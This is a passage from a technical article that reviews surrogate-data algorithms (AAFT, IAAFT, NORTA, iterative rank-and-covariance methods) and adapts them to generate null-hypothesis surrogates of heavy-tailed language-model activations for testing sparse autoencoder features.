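xₙ = 0.95 xₙ₋₁ + ηₙ,  sₙ = xₙ √|xₙ|,

where ηₙ is Gaussian noise. The second formula is an increasing function of xₙ, so the data are a distorted Gaussian process and nothing more. The test statistic was the error of a simple nonlinear forecast, which predicts the next value by averaging what followed similar moments in the past. Each test used 19 surrogates and rejected the null hypothesis if the data were more predictable than all of them. A correct test rejects 5 per cent of the time.

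In 300 tests, AAFT surrogates led to rejection in 66 per cent of cases (±5 points). With IAAFT, the rate reached the correct 5 per cent after about seven iterations. AAFT led to too many rejections because its flattened spectrum weakens the surrogates' autocorrelation, which makes them harder to predict than the data. Schreiber and Schmitz call the example particularly dramatic because the correlations are so strong, although the distortion itself is mild. The 66 per cent rate is therefore not typical of AAFT, but it shows that surrogates with an exact marginal and a roughly correct spectrum can still make the test useless.

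Seven iterations are not a general rule either. Kugiumtzis, in *Test your surrogate data before you test for nonlinearity*, raised a more weakly correlated process to powers from 1 to 10 and made 40 surrogates for each of 100 realisations. AAFT worked for the odd powers, which are increasing functions, but gave surrogates with too little autocorrelation for the even powers, which are not. IAAFT roughly reversed this pattern. After the final rank step, the correlation between neighbouring values was more biased for odd powers than for even ones, and Kugiumtzis could not explain why. The bias was the same with 16,384 points as with 2,048. This seems inconsistent with the 1/√N improvement that Schreiber and Schmitz measured, although their process was more strongly correlated and they measured the error over a smoothed spectrum instead of at one delay.

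Tests that used these IAAFT surrogates with a linear statistic, one that depends only on the autocorrelation, rejected far too often in almost every case. Using the output of the spectral step instead removed the linear mismatch, but a nonlinear statistic still gave too many false rejections for the third and fifth powers. Kugiumtzis suspected that the slightly wrong marginal caused them. He generally preferred the exact spectrum, except where details of the distribution matter, such as important outliers, as they do for heavy-tailed activations.

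### Solving for the Gaussian correlation

In a later paper, Kugiumtzis, in *Statically Transformed Autoregressive Process and Surrogate Data Test for Nonlinearity*, replaced iteration with a calculation. A surrogate with the right marginal is easy to produce from a Gaussian process U by an increasing function g, which sends each Gaussian value to the data value at the same point in the distribution:

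Z = g(U) = F⁻¹(Φ(U)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian and F is that of the data. The difficulty is that g changes the correlations. If U has correlation ρ at some delay, Z has a different correlation φ(ρ) at the same delay. Kugiumtzis solves for the ρ that makes φ(ρ) equal to the correlation in the data. This ρ is the underlying Gaussian correlation.

For the cube, g(U) = U³, one can find φ by hand. If U and V are standard Gaussians with correlation ρ, the covariance of U³ and V³ is 9ρ + 6ρ³, and each cube has variance 15. Hence

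φ(ρ) = 0.6ρ + 0.4ρ³.

Suppose the data have a correlation of 0.5. A Gaussian process with that correlation would have a correlation of only 0.35 after cubing. To get 0.5 after cubing, the Gaussian process needs a correlation ρ that satisfies 0.6ρ + 0.4ρ³ = 0.5, which gives ρ ≈ 0.65.

For real data, g has no formula, so the algorithm fits a polynomial to it, usually of degree 10 or less. The polynomial's coefficients and the moments of the Gaussian give φ as another polynomial, which the algorithm solves at each delay. It then builds an autoregressive process with the resulting Gaussian correlations, runs it and arranges the data's values in the rank order of the output. The fit depends on the random numbers used to estimate g, so Kugiumtzis repeated the procedure 40 times and kept the process whose surrogate best matched the data's autocorrelation. If no unique solution exists, the algorithm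 starts again with new random numbers.

The surrogates have exactly the data's marginal because they reuse its values. Their autocorrelation is right only on average and varies between surrogates, as it does between real samples of the same process. *Constrained-Realization Monte-Carlo method for Hypothesis Testing* (Theiler and Prichard, 1996) distinguishes methods that fit a model and sample from it, as this one does, from methods that impose the data's properties directly on each surrogate, as AAFT and IAAFT do.

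Kugiumtzis compared his method with AAFT and IAAFT on three simulated systems: the cube of an autoregressive process, the square of that process, and one coordinate of the Rössler system, a deterministic chaotic system that violates the null hypothesis. For each system he generated 100 realisations of 2,048 points, and for each realisation 40 surrogates of each type. The statistics measured how well polynomials of increasing complexity predicted the next value. The first five terms were linear, so a sound surrogate should not differ from the data until the nonlinear terms enter.

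With the linear statistics, his surrogates led to no rejections on any system. AAFT gave a rejection rate of about 5 per cent for the cube and very high rates for the other two systems, while IAAFT gave very high rates for all three. The nonlinear statistics showed the same pattern for the cube and the square. On the Rössler system, his surrogates correctly led to rejection in every case once a few nonlinear terms were included, whereas AAFT and IAAFT had already led to rejections for the wrong reason, on the linear terms.

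The IAAFT result is explained by the surrogates' small spread, even though IAAFT matched the linear statistics more closely on average than his own method did. IAAFT surrogates differed from one another 10 to 20 times less than the other two types. Suppose the surrogates' mean is off by 0.001. If the standard deviation across surrogates is 0.006, the error is a sixth of a standard deviation and does no harm. If it is 0.0004, the same error is 2.5 standard deviations, and the data will probably rank outside nearly all the surrogates.

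The comparison warrants caution because Kugiumtzis was testing his own method on a few simulated systems. The squared process is also a debatable example. He counts it as consistent with the null hypothesis, but Schreiber and Schmitz require an invertible function, and squaring is not invertible. IAAFT also failed on the cube, which satisfies both definitions. The greater spread lowers power on short series. On 296 sunspot numbers, AAFT and IAAFT rejected the null hypothesis and his method did not.

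In their later review, Schreiber and Schmitz accept the problem with small spreads and give their own example. They made 200 IAAFT surrogates of a strongly correlated series and tracked a linear statistic, the correlation between neighbouring values. Iteration brought the surrogates' average much closer to the data's value, but the two still differed by more than two standard deviations. They also endorse Kugiumtzis's precaution of first running the test with a statistic the surrogates are supposed to match. If that test rejects, the surrogates are faulty, and a rejection with any other statistic is hard to interpret.

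### Phases that do not stay random

IAAFT can also make the opposite error and hide real structure. Phase randomisation removes nonlinear structure because the new phases are independent, but the rank step doesn't guarantee that they stay independent. Räth and Monetti (2008), in *Surrogates with random Fourier Phases*, checked whether they do by plotting the phase at each frequency against the phase at the next one. Independent phases fill such a plot evenly.

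Räth and Monetti took a Gaussian autoregressive series, whose phases showed no pattern, and replaced two of its points with spikes. The phases became strongly correlated because, by the formula for Sₖ, a lone spike at time m has the phase 2πkm/N at frequency k, which increases by the same amount from each frequency to the next. An IAAFT surrogate of the spiky series also had correlated phases, as expected, because it contained the same spikes. But some correlation remained after they removed the spikes from the surrogate, and they concluded that the iteration had introduced it.

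A follow-up by Räth, Gliozzi and colleagues (2011), *Revisiting algorithms for generating surrogate time series*, showed more clearly how common this is. They made 200 surrogates of each type for the X-ray brightness of a galaxy and for more than a century of daily Dow Jones returns, which have heavy tails. Up to 138 of the 200 IAAFT surrogates and 110 of the AAFT surrogates had phase correlations beyond three standard deviations. This weakened the test considerably, and with either kind of surrogate, a nonlinear forecast statistic failed to reach three standard deviations on both series. When they remapped the data to a Gaussian marginal and used plain phase randomisation, the same statistic reached about eight for the galaxy and six for the stock index.

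To control the phases, Räth and Monetti's repair first remaps the data to a Gaussian marginal, then combines the data's amplitudes with random phases. After each rank step, it restores the random phases and lets the amplitudes drift slightly, whereas IAAFT restores the amplitudes and keeps the disturbed phases. It repeats this until the marginal settles, and omits the last rank step so that the final phases are exactly as drawn. A second version also lets the spectrum vary between surrogates, because the first version's spectra varied far less than those of real samples from one process.

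On the Lorenz system, another standard chaotic example, the first version did not clearly improve detection. The data differed from its surrogates by 5.8 standard deviations, compared with 6.9 for AAFT and 5.1 for IAAFT. When all the surrogates had varying spectra, the differences were 5.9 for the second version, 3.6 for AAFT and 2.1 for IAAFT, so only IAAFT failed to detect the structure.

The repair has a drawback for heavy-tailed data because it applies to a Gaussian version of the data and never restores the original marginal. Kugiumtzis had objected earlier that a result about "Gaussianised" data need not hold for the original. If the null hypothesis is an increasing function of a Gaussian process, the remapped test is still a fair test of it. But it cannot show how a procedure behaves on the heavy-tailed values themselves, which the SAE comparison requires. Part of the phase correlation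 is also legitimate for heavy-tailed data. Independent draws from a heavy-tailed distribution satisfy the null hypothesis, but they also contain spikes that correlate their phases, so only the correlation that the iteration adds beyond this is an error.

### Annealing over permutations

Schreiber's 1998 method searches the permutations of the data, all of which have the exact marginal, for one with the right autocorrelation. It doesn't use the Fourier transform. The user defines a measure of mismatch E, for example the largest difference between the surrogate's autocovariance and the data's over all delays. The method then reduces E by simulated annealing. It starts from a random shuffle and repeatedly proposes to swap two values. It accepts any swap that lowers E, and accepts one that raises E by ΔE with probability e^(−ΔE/T). The temperature T falls slowly, so the search can leave poor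 arrangements early on and settles into a good one later.

Schreiber compared the methods on 1,000 points from the cube of a strongly correlated autoregressive process. The run times come from a 1990s workstation, so they are useful only for comparing the methods with one another.

| Method | Remaining error in autocovariance | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 0.82 | – |
| AAFT | 0.08 | 0.01 seconds |
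| IAAFT, about 200 iterations | 0.03 | 2 seconds |
| Annealing, fast cooling | 0.0055 | 2 minutes |
| Annealing, medium cooling | 0.0009 | 25 minutes |
| Annealing, slow cooling | 0.0003 | 10 hours |

Even such close matching leaves an enormous number of permutations besides the original data. Schreiber and Schmitz calculate that if only one permutation in 10⁴⁵ were accurate enough, a series of 1,000 points would still have about 10²⁵²² acceptable ones. The greater advantage of annealing is that the cost function can include almost any property. In one example, Schreiber preserved a changing variance. In another, he randomised a person's heart rate while preserving its correlation with an unaltered record of their breathing.

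### Several series at once

With several simultaneous series, the surrogate must also keep the correlations between them. Prichard and Theiler (1994), in *Generating surrogate data for time series with several simultaneously measured variables*, found a simple way to do so. The correlations between series j and k depend on their amplitudes and on the difference between their phases at each frequency:

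Xⱼ*(f) Xₖ(f) = Aⱼ(f) Aₖ(f) e^(i[φₖ(f) − φⱼ(f)]).

Adding the same random phase to every series at a given frequency, and drawing a new phase for each frequency, leaves the phase differences between series unchanged. The surrogate therefore keeps every correlation within and between the series, including the ordinary covariance matrix. The phase step preserves these exactly, but applying a rank step to each series afterwards disturbs both the covariances and the spectra.

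Schreiber and Schmitz extended IAAFT to multiple series recorded together. Their rank step treats each series separately. Their spectral step restores the data's amplitudes and the phase differences between series, using the common phase shift at each frequency that changes the current phases least. For a breath rate and heart rate recorded together over 1,944 points, the algorithm took 188 iterations to settle. Surrogates built for each series separately lost the correlation between the two. An activation matrix has hundreds or thousands of columns. The version for activation vectors replaces the spectral step with one that restores the covariance between columns.

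## Building the surrogate for activation vectors

The rank step of IAAFT applies unchanged to an activation matrix. The correlation to preserve is now between columns, so a matrix square root replaces the Fourier step.

Let Z be a matrix with n rows and d uncorrelated columns, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let R be the target correlation matrix. If W is a square root of R, meaning that WᵀW = R, then Y = ZW has correlation matrix R. The Fourier step is a special case. For a series whose ends are joined, the waves are the eigenvectors of the autocorrelation matrix, so adjusting their amplitudes amounts to multiplying by a root of that matrix. For activations, the eigenvectors of the correlation matrix aren't known in advance, so the root has to come from a numerical decomposition.

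Every correlation matrix has many square roots. The Cholesky root is triangular, so column k of Y mixes only the first k columns of Z. The symmetric root treats all columns alike. The choice of root affects the result unless Z is Gaussian, in which case rotating its independent rows does not change their distribution.

Rank remapping reproduces the mean and variance of each column exactly, so matching the covariance only requires matching the correlations. A matrix with 4,096 columns has 8,386,560 pairwise correlations. The four methods below come from stochastic simulation, psychology and climate science, and their use on activation matrices is a proposal.

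### One pass of rank remapping

Iman and Conover published the simplest method in 1982 for generating correlated inputs to simulations. Applied to an activation matrix X, it runs as follows:

1. Sort each column of X and compute the correlation matrix R of the real data.
2. Fill a matrix Z of the same size with independent standard Gaussian numbers.
3. Compute the sample correlation matrix of Z, factor it as FᵀF, and multiply Z by F⁻¹. This removes the small chance correlations between the columns.
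4. Multiply the result by W, where WᵀW = R, to get Y.
5. In each column, arrange the sorted real values in the rank order of the same column of Y.

In the original version, every column of Z holds the same n evenly spaced Gaussian quantiles, shuffled separately. *The Iman-Conover Method*, a page in the manual for the statistical software package aggregate, works through an example with 20 rows and four skewed columns. The correlations match their targets exactly after the fourth step, but after the last step, those with targets of 0.80, 0.40 and 0.30 are 0.85, 0.26 and 0.19. Much of this error is chance because there are so few rows. According to the page, larger samples usually come very close to the targets, especially when the marginals are fairly symmetric.

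Remapping can greatly weaken correlations between heavy-tailed activations. Suppose two columns resemble the earlier spiky one, each zero except at one token in 1,000. If their underlying Gaussian correlation is 0.5, a spike in one coincides with a spike in the other only about 5.4 per cent of the time, and the correlation after remapping is about 0.05. A test using a surrogate with a tenth of the real correlation would reject the null hypothesis for reasons unrelated to sparse features.

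One can reduce this error by computing R from Gaussian scores. As AAFT does in its first step, one replaces each real column with Gaussian values in the same rank order, then uses the correlation matrix of those values as R. If the null hypothesis is true, that is, if the data are correlated Gaussians passed through increasing functions, this recovers the underlying Gaussian correlation, apart from sampling error. The surrogate's covariance may still be wrong if the null hypothesis is false, and a test could then reject because of the covariance alone.

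### Solving for the underlying Gaussian correlation

The NORTA method ("normal to anything") chooses the Gaussian correlations so that the remapped columns have the right ones. Cario and Nelson introduced it in *Modeling and Generating Random Vectors with Arbitrary Marginal Distributions and Correlation Matrix*. For columns j and k, let φⱼₖ(ρ) be the correlation they have after remapping if their underlying Gaussian correlation is ρ. The steps are:

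1. For each pair of columns, solve φⱼₖ(ρ) = rⱼₖ, where rⱼₖ is the real correlation.
2. Assemble the solutions into a matrix. If no Gaussian distribution can have that matrix, replace it with a nearby one that is possible.
3. Draw n rows of Gaussian numbers with this correlation matrix.
4. Map each column to its real marginal, either by rank remapping or through the function g(u) = F⁻¹(Φ(u)) from the previous section.

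Ghosh and Henderson (2002), in *Properties of the NORTA Method in Higher Dimensions*, describe Iman and Conover's method as an approximate version of the same transformation. They explain that a one-dimensional search can solve the first step because each output correlation depends only on the matching Gaussian correlation and, under mild conditions, φⱼₖ is continuous and never decreases. *Using a generative model for out-of-sample testing of two-stage stochastic programs* (2026) still finds each entry by line search. For the pair of spiky columns, an output correlation of 0.5 requires a Gaussian correlation of about 0.92.

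The computation is slow because each pair of variables needs its own equation. *Initialization for NORTA* gives the total as n(n − 1)/2 nonlinear equations for n variables, which is the 8.4 million above. Kugiumtzis and Bora-Senta (2014), in *Simulation of Multivariate Non-Gaussian Autoregressive Time Series with Given Autocovariance and Marginals*, avoid numerical integration by approximating each g with straight-line segments. On samples of 128 values, their code took 0.45 seconds to compute a correlation, compared with 1.55 seconds for integration. At 0.45 seconds each, 8.4 million pairs would take about 44 days to compute one after another.

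A series expansion is much cheaper. Let aⱼₘ be the average of gⱼ(u)hₘ(u) for standard Gaussian u, where hₘ is the Hermite polynomial of degree m, scaled to have variance 1. The covariance after mapping is then

aⱼ₁aₖ₁ρ + aⱼ₂aₖ₂ρ² + aⱼ₃aₖ₃ρ³ + …

For the cube, a₁ = 3, a₃ = √6 and the rest are zero, which gives the 9ρ + 6ρ³ of the previous section. The coefficients need computing only once per column, and each pair of columns then requires solving a small polynomial equation. Columns with rare spikes need many terms, however. In the spiky column, the linear term accounts for only 1.1 per cent of the variance.

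The segments have a similar weakness. Kugiumtzis and Bora-Senta divided the Gaussian distribution at 20 equally probable breakpoints and found little benefit in using more. The top segment then covers nearly 5 per cent of the tokens, and a straight line across it cannot represent a spike that occurs in 0.1 per cent of them. They tested cubed and squared Gaussian processes and left more extreme marginals for later work.

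### Correcting all the correlations at once

Ruscio and Kaczetow replaced the equations with trial and error in *Simulating Multivariate Nonnormal Data Using an Iterative Algorithm* (2008). Their method works with empirical samples, discrete data and distributions whose moments are undefined. It uses an intermediate correlation matrix for the Gaussian variables, which starts equal to the target:

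1. Draw the independent Gaussian numbers once and keep them.
2. Give them the intermediate correlations and rank-remap every column.
3. Subtract the resulting correlations from the target. If the error is the smallest so far, store the intermediate matrix and add the differences to it.
4. If the error is not the smallest so far, return to the stored matrix and add half of its differences instead, then a quarter, and so on.
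5. Stop after a set number of trials without improvement, and use the stored matrix.

Each pass updates all 8.4 million correlations together. For the pair of spiky columns, the intermediate value starts at 0.5 and yields a correlation of 0.05. Adding the shortfall raises the intermediate value to 0.95, which yields 0.58. The next correction lowers it to 0.87, which yields 0.37, further from the target. The method therefore returns to 0.95 and applies half the correction, giving 0.91, which yields 0.46. Further halvings settle near 0.92.

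The halving is essential for spiky columns. Kugiumtzis and Bora-Senta solve each equation by repeatedly adding the full difference, which can fail to converge. If a small change in the Gaussian correlation changes the output by more than twice as much, each full correction overshoots by more than the last, and near 0.92 the ratio is about three. They argue that the method always converges because φ increases and the output correlation is never larger than the Gaussian one, but those conditions are not sufficient. Bisection avoids the problem when one solves the pairs separately.

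The published code needs some changes. Schönbrodt (2012), in *Code for generating correlating variables with arbitrary distributions*, corrected errors in the original. His version stops after five trials without improvement, and by default it fills each column by sampling from the data with replacement. With n draws from n values, a value that occurs at only one token is missing about 37 per cent of the time, so a surrogate should reuse the real column. That column must be sorted first, but the replacement line suggested in the code's comments omits this step.

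The code also builds the Gaussian variables from a limited number of shared factors, which it finds by factor analysis. Liu (2019), whose software package *SimJoint* combines this method with Iman and Conover's, considers the factor analysis computationally demanding and unnecessary. Liu uses a matrix root instead and reports that random step sizes can greatly reduce the final error.

### Alternating between covariance and ranks

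The closest counterpart of IAAFT corrects the covariance and the marginals in turn:

1. Start from an n × d matrix of independent Gaussian numbers.
2. Compute the current covariance matrix A, factor it and the target Σ as A = VᵀV and Σ = WᵀW, and multiply the centred data by V⁻¹W. The covariance is now exactly Σ, but the marginals have changed.
3. Rank-remap each column to the real values. The marginals are now exact, but the covariance has changed.
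4. Repeat the last two steps until the covariance error stops falling, and finish with a rank remap.

Climate science provides a precedent for correcting distributions and correlations together, since climate models get both wrong for variables such as temperature and rainfall. Cannon's *MBC-QDM.R* corrects them by alternating a Cholesky rescaling of the covariance with quantile mapping, which replaces each value with the one at the same quantile of the observed distribution. The code runs for up to 20 iterations by default, then puts the corrected values in the final rank order. A second version works on ranks throughout and matches rank correlations instead. The packaged release, CRAN's *MBC* (2026), also includes an alternative to the Cholesky step that moves Gaussian data less than any other linear map producing the target covariance.

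The climate code starts from the output of a climate model and partly keeps that output's dependence, whereas a surrogate should start from noise. The package's third algorithm, which applies quantile mapping along randomly rotated axes, is also unsuitable for surrogates. It is designed to reproduce the whole joint distribution of the observations, so on activations it would rebuild the sparse features that the surrogate should lack.

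The alternating method can also get stuck. Suppose the target correlation for the two spiky columns is 0.5. The first pass gives 0.05, as before. The next covariance step, using the Cholesky root, replaces the second column with 0.45 times the first plus 0.87 times the second. A spike that occurs only in the first column produces a value of about 14 in the second, while the second column's own spikes are 27 or more. The second column's 1,000 largest values are therefore still at the same tokens, so the rank step restores the matrix from before the covariance step, and the correlation stays at 0.05 however long the algorithm runs.

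Cannon's stopping rule would not reveal this, because it ends the run when the correlations change by less than 0.0001 on average between iterations, and a stuck run meets that condition immediately. The rule should compare the correlations with the target instead.

Columns with a continuous spread of values are less likely to get stuck, because small shifts change the ranks of those values. But massive activations are spikes of nearly fixed height, and they can leave the covariance far from its target.

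Liu adds a final stage that avoids getting stuck. It picks a pair of columns with a large error, swaps two values within one of them, and keeps the swap if the total error falls. Each swap that makes two spikes coincide raises the correlation in the example by 0.001, so about 450 such swaps would bring it to 0.5. Liu notes that the columns then no longer have a Gaussian copula, the dependence that results when correlated Gaussian variables each pass through an increasing function. Because the swaps match the covariance by directly making spikes coincide, they can create the kind of joint structure that the test is meant to detect.

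### The danger of starting from shuffled data

For heavy-tailed activations, starting the alternating method from the real matrix with each column shuffled separately can put sparse features into the surrogate. This start gives the right marginals from the beginning, so the covariance step only has to add the correlations. Tan and colleagues describe IAAFT with this kind of start, and Liu's package uses a shuffled copy of the data as its default noise.

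Call the shuffled, standardised columns s₁ to s_d. They are independent and heavy-tailed. The covariance step turns each row s into y = sW, or

y = s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + … + s_d w_d,

where wⱼ is row j of W. When sⱼ is extreme and the others are ordinary, y is a large multiple of the fixed direction wⱼ plus some background. This is the model that sparse dictionary learning assumes: rarely large coefficients, each multiplying its own direction. An SAE trained on y can lower its loss by learning the directions wⱼ, although nothing in the real data put them there.

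The effect is visible in the kurtosis. Give sⱼ an excess kurtosis of κⱼ, and choose weights v so that the combination yv has variance 1. Then yv = s(Wv), and its excess kurtosis is

u₁⁴κ₁ + u₂⁴κ₂ + … + u_d⁴κ_d, where u = Wv.

Setting v to column j of W⁻¹ makes u zero except for a 1 in position j, so the resulting combination of columns has the full excess kurtosis κⱼ. Each of these d combinations generally involves many columns. With a Gaussian start, every κⱼ is zero, so no combination has excess kurtosis at this stage.

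The directions can be spread over many columns. Suppose 512 heavy-tailed columns have pairwise correlations of 0.5. The symmetric square root of their correlation matrix has 0.737 on the diagonal and 0.030 elsewhere. A value of 30 in one shuffled column then adds about 22 to its own column and 0.9 to each of the other 511. Those small additions make up 46 per cent of the direction's squared length. An SAE entry pointing along this direction would count as a feature distributed over the whole space by the usual measures.

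The rank step that follows changes the sizes of the values but keeps their order in each column, so it usually distorts this structure without removing it. In a column of zeros and equal spikes, however, the rank step moves the spikes back to the tokens they came from, which removes both the artificial feature and the correlation.

aggregate's manual page shows how much the starting noise matters. It generated three sets of 1,000 pairs with identical marginals and a correlation of about 0.643, using Gaussian, exponential and uniform noise. Gaussian noise gave roughly elliptical contours, and the other two gave visibly different shapes. The sum of the two columns had a higher kurtosis with exponential noise than with Gaussian noise. All three sets would pass a check of the marginals and the correlation.

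IAAFT left phase correlations in Räth and Monetti's spiky time series, so they too concluded that one must always remap the data to a Gaussian marginal before iterating.

### What later iterations can add

Starting from Gaussian data makes only the first covariance step safe. After the first rank remap, the columns have heavy tails, and every later covariance step mixes them. The amount of mixing depends on the remaining error. For two nearly uncorrelated columns whose correlation is 0.02 too low, the symmetric root adds about 0.01 times each column to the other, so a value of 30 in one column shifts the other by 0.3. The Cholesky root applies the whole correction to the later column, so a value of 30 in the earlier column shifts it by 0.6.

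A shift of 0.3 is hard to see in one column, but the same token can shift many columns at once. If the spiky column has an error of this size with each of 500 other columns, each of its spikes moves the row by 0.3 × √500, or about 6.7, in a single direction.

The correction also depends mostly on the most extreme tokens. Adding a multiple of column j to column k raises their covariance by that multiple of column j's variance, and each token contributes to that variance in proportion to its squared distance from the mean. In the earlier example of a massive activation, 0.1 per cent of the tokens accounted for 99.8 per cent of the variance, so they would also supply 99.8 per cent of the added covariance before the next rank step. Ruscio and Kaczetow's method and NORTA avoid this because they change only the Gaussian correlations and never mix heavy-tailed columns.

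Users of the alternating method can limit the damage by starting from the solved Gaussian correlations, which leaves little error to correct. They can easily check the result by converting each surrogate column back to Gaussian scores and searching for non-Gaussian directions, for example with independent component analysis. A Gaussian copula has no such directions beyond sampling error, so any that the search finds consistently come from the algorithm.

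| Method | Covariance | Dependence between columns | Work for a million tokens in 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iman and Conover | Approximate, and poor for rare spikes | Gaussian copula | One matrix multiplication and 4,096 sorts |
| NORTA | Right on average if a valid solution exists | Gaussian copula | 8.4 million equations, then one pass |
| Ruscio and Kaczetow | As NORTA, to within the final error | Gaussian copula | One pass and one covariance matrix per trial |
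| Alternating | Often close, but can get stuck | Gaussian copula only after the first pass | One pass and one covariance matrix per iteration |

All four methods give exact marginals if they end with rank remapping. One matrix multiplication at this size takes about 17 trillion multiplications and as many additions. Correlations that are "right on average" still vary by chance between surrogates. In the pair of spiky columns with a Gaussian correlation of 0.5, about 54 of the 1,000 spikes in a million tokens coincide, give or take seven, so the correlation varies by about 0.007.

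Ruscio and Kaczetow's method with a matrix root in place of the factor analysis looks like the best default. It handles all pairs together, corrects the loss of correlation that spikes cause, and keeps the Gaussian copula that the null hypothesis specifies.

### Memory, quantile tables and ties

A million tokens in 4,096 dimensions take 16.4 GB at four bytes a value. Liu's package holds three matrices of that size, which would need about 98 GB in double precision. Keeping the Gaussian matrix on disk and remapping a few columns at a time saves memory. A block of 256 columns takes about 1 GB in single precision.

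Streaming avoids storing the surrogate. The generator computes the Gaussian correlations in advance, stores a table of quantiles for each column, and produces the rows in batches. It replaces each Gaussian value u with the table's entry for the probability Φ(u), then passes the batch straight to the SAE. The marginals are then correct only on average. For example, a spike with a probability of one in 1,000 will occur about 1,000 times in a million tokens, with a standard deviation of about 32.

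The table needs closely spaced entries in the tails. Suppose a column has variance 1 at ordinary tokens and a value of 1,000 at one token in 4,096, as when a massive activation occurs once per sequence. A table with an entry at every 0.1 per cent has its last two entries at the 99.9th percentile, where the value is about 3, and at the maximum, which is 1,000. Linear interpolation between them produces values that never occur in the real data. The surrogate's variance is then about 335 instead of 245, and its excess kurtosis is about 1,800 instead of 4,060.

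The solution is to store the extremes individually and not interpolate between them. Keeping the 10,000 largest and 10,000 smallest of each column's million values, with 1,000 quantiles in between, takes about 344 MB for all 4,096 columns. By default, Cannon's code uses as many quantiles as samples, which avoids the problem but saves no memory.

Low-precision formats produce many ties. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 has only 128 distinct numbers from 1 up to 2, so a column of a million tokens repeats most of its values many times. Ties matter when ranking the real data, such as when computing Gaussian scores, but they are harmless in the sorted list that rank remapping copies from, because equal values are interchangeable.

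Cannon's code breaks ties by row order by default. If two independent columns are zero at 99.9 per cent of tokens, this gives their zeros almost the same increasing sequence of scores, and the correlation of the scores is about 0.99. Breaking ties randomly and separately in each column reduces the correlation to about zero.

### Keeping correlation along the token sequence

The methods so far treat the rows as independent draws, but neighbouring tokens in a text have related activations. If the test statistic depends on token order, or if the number of effectively independent tokens matters, the surrogate should keep this correlation as well. The multivariate phase randomisation of Prichard and Theiler can do this:

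1. Join the texts into one long sequence, without their first tokens.
2. Replace each column by Gaussian scores in the same rank order.
3. Take the Fourier transform of each column along the sequence. At each frequency, add the same random phase to all columns, and transform back.
4. Rank-remap each column to its real values.

The phase step preserves the correlations between the Gaussian scores, but the final remap disturbs them, as with other time series. This variant needs no matrix root, and 4,096 Fourier transforms of a million values take less arithmetic than multiplying a million vectors by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

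Since all columns receive the same phases, the third step amounts to replacing each row with a weighted sum of all n rows,

x̃ₜ = Σₛ cₜ₋ₛ xₛ, with Σ c² = 1.

The weights c are random and the same for every column. With a million rows, each weight is tiny, so a sparse feature that is active at a few tokens contributes only slightly to every row. With a single text of 128 tokens, the typical weight is about 0.09 and strong features may remain in weakened form, so the sequence should be long.

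First tokens need separate treatment because their massive activations occur at fixed positions. If every text has the same length, a spike at each first token makes the column nearly periodic. Phase randomisation preserves the period, so the surrogate repeats almost the same pattern in every text. One can leave the first tokens out of both the data and the surrogates, or build a separate surrogate for them.

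Schreiber and Schmitz's iteration for several series could reduce the error left by the final remap. But its later Fourier steps would work on heavy-tailed values, so they could create structure, just as the later covariance steps could.

Kugiumtzis and Bora-Senta adapt NORTA to this problem. They solve for the Gaussian correlation of every pair of columns at every delay up to a chosen maximum, then generate the Gaussian rows from an autoregressive process in which each row depends on several earlier ones. In their tests, with at most five columns, the correlations matched well for series of up to about 4,000 points and occasionally deviated slightly in longer ones. With 4,096 columns and four delays, the method would have to solve for about 75 million correlations, so it is practical only on a small selection of columns.

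A compromise that needs less computation is to give every column the same correlation over time. Each row of independent Gaussian numbers is the previous row times *a*, plus fresh noise times √(1 − *a*²), with *a* between 0 and 1. The rows are then multiplied by the matrix root as usual. Before the remap, every column has a correlation of *a* with itself one token later, and the correlations between columns at the same token are unchanged. This captures the average persistence of the activations but not how persistence differs between columns.

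## How far covariance and heavy-tailed marginals can be matched together

A surrogate cannot combine arbitrary marginals with an arbitrary covariance. Fixing the values in two columns limits the range of correlations between them, and a Gaussian copula may be unable to match all the pairwise correlations at once. Both limits become tighter as the tails get heavier.

### The range for a single pair

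Let F and G be the cumulative distribution functions of two columns, and let H(x, y) be the probability that the first value is at most x and the second at most y. The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds state that

max(F(x) + G(y) − 1, 0) ≤ H(x, y) ≤ min(F(x), G(y)).

The covariance is the integral of H(x, y) − F(x)G(y) over all x and y. It is therefore largest when H equals the upper bound everywhere and smallest when H equals the lower bound. In a dataset, sorting both columns in ascending order gives the upper bound, and reversing one of them gives the lower. For n pairs of values, the largest possible correlation is

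r_max = (Σₜ x₍ₜ₎y₍ₜ₎ − n x̄ ȳ) / ((n − 1) sₓ s_y),

where x₍ₜ₎ and y₍ₜ₎ are the sorted values and sₓ and s_y the standard deviations. Kugiumtzis and Bora-Senta give this formula, although their printed version omits the factor n before the means. Replacing y₍ₜ₎ with y₍ₙ₊₁₋ₜ₎ gives the smallest possible correlation.

Take the earlier spiky column, which is zero except at 0.1 per cent of tokens, and pair it with a Gaussian column. The correlation is largest when the spikes fall on the top 0.1 per cent of the Gaussian values, which average 3.37 standard deviations. If p is the share of tokens with a spike and z is the value that a standard Gaussian exceeds with probability p, then

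r_max = e^(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p)).

For p = 0.001, z is about 3.09 and the limit is about 0.107. The height of the spikes cancels out, so the limit depends only on their frequency. It is 0.27 when spikes occur at 1 per cent of tokens and 0.04 when they occur at 0.01 per cent.

The range of possible correlations can also be lopsided. If two columns both spike upwards at 0.1 per cent of tokens, their correlation can be as high as 1 but no lower than about −0.001, which it reaches when no spikes coincide. If one column spikes ten times as often as the other, the upper limit falls to 0.31.

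A correlation observed in real activations is always within the range, because the real pairing is one possible arrangement of the two columns. A Gaussian copula can reproduce it for that pair. The correlation after mapping reaches its lower limit when the underlying Gaussian correlation ρ is −1 and its upper limit when ρ is 1, so some ρ in between gives the observed correlation. Ghosh and Henderson trace this two-column result to work by Whitt in 1976. For the spiky and Gaussian columns, the output correlation is 0.107ρ. If the Gaussian column averages 1.58 standard deviations at the spiking tokens, the observed correlation is 0.05, and ρ must be 0.47.

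The guarantee fails if the marginals and the correlations come from different rows, for example if the covariance includes first tokens and the marginals do not. *Unconditional and conditional simulation of nonstationary and non-Gaussian vector and field* (2022) replaces any target correlation outside the attainable range with the nearest limit and sets the Gaussian correlation to 1 or −1. That makes sense when an engineer specifies the correlations by hand. With activations, a target outside the range indicates a mistake in the pipeline, and it is better to recompute the marginals and the correlations from the same rows.

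### When the pairs do not fit together

A correlation matrix must be positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues, because otherwise some weighted sum of the columns would have a negative variance. Correlations computed from a single dataset meet this condition automatically, but the underlying Gaussian correlations may not, because NORTA solves for each one separately.

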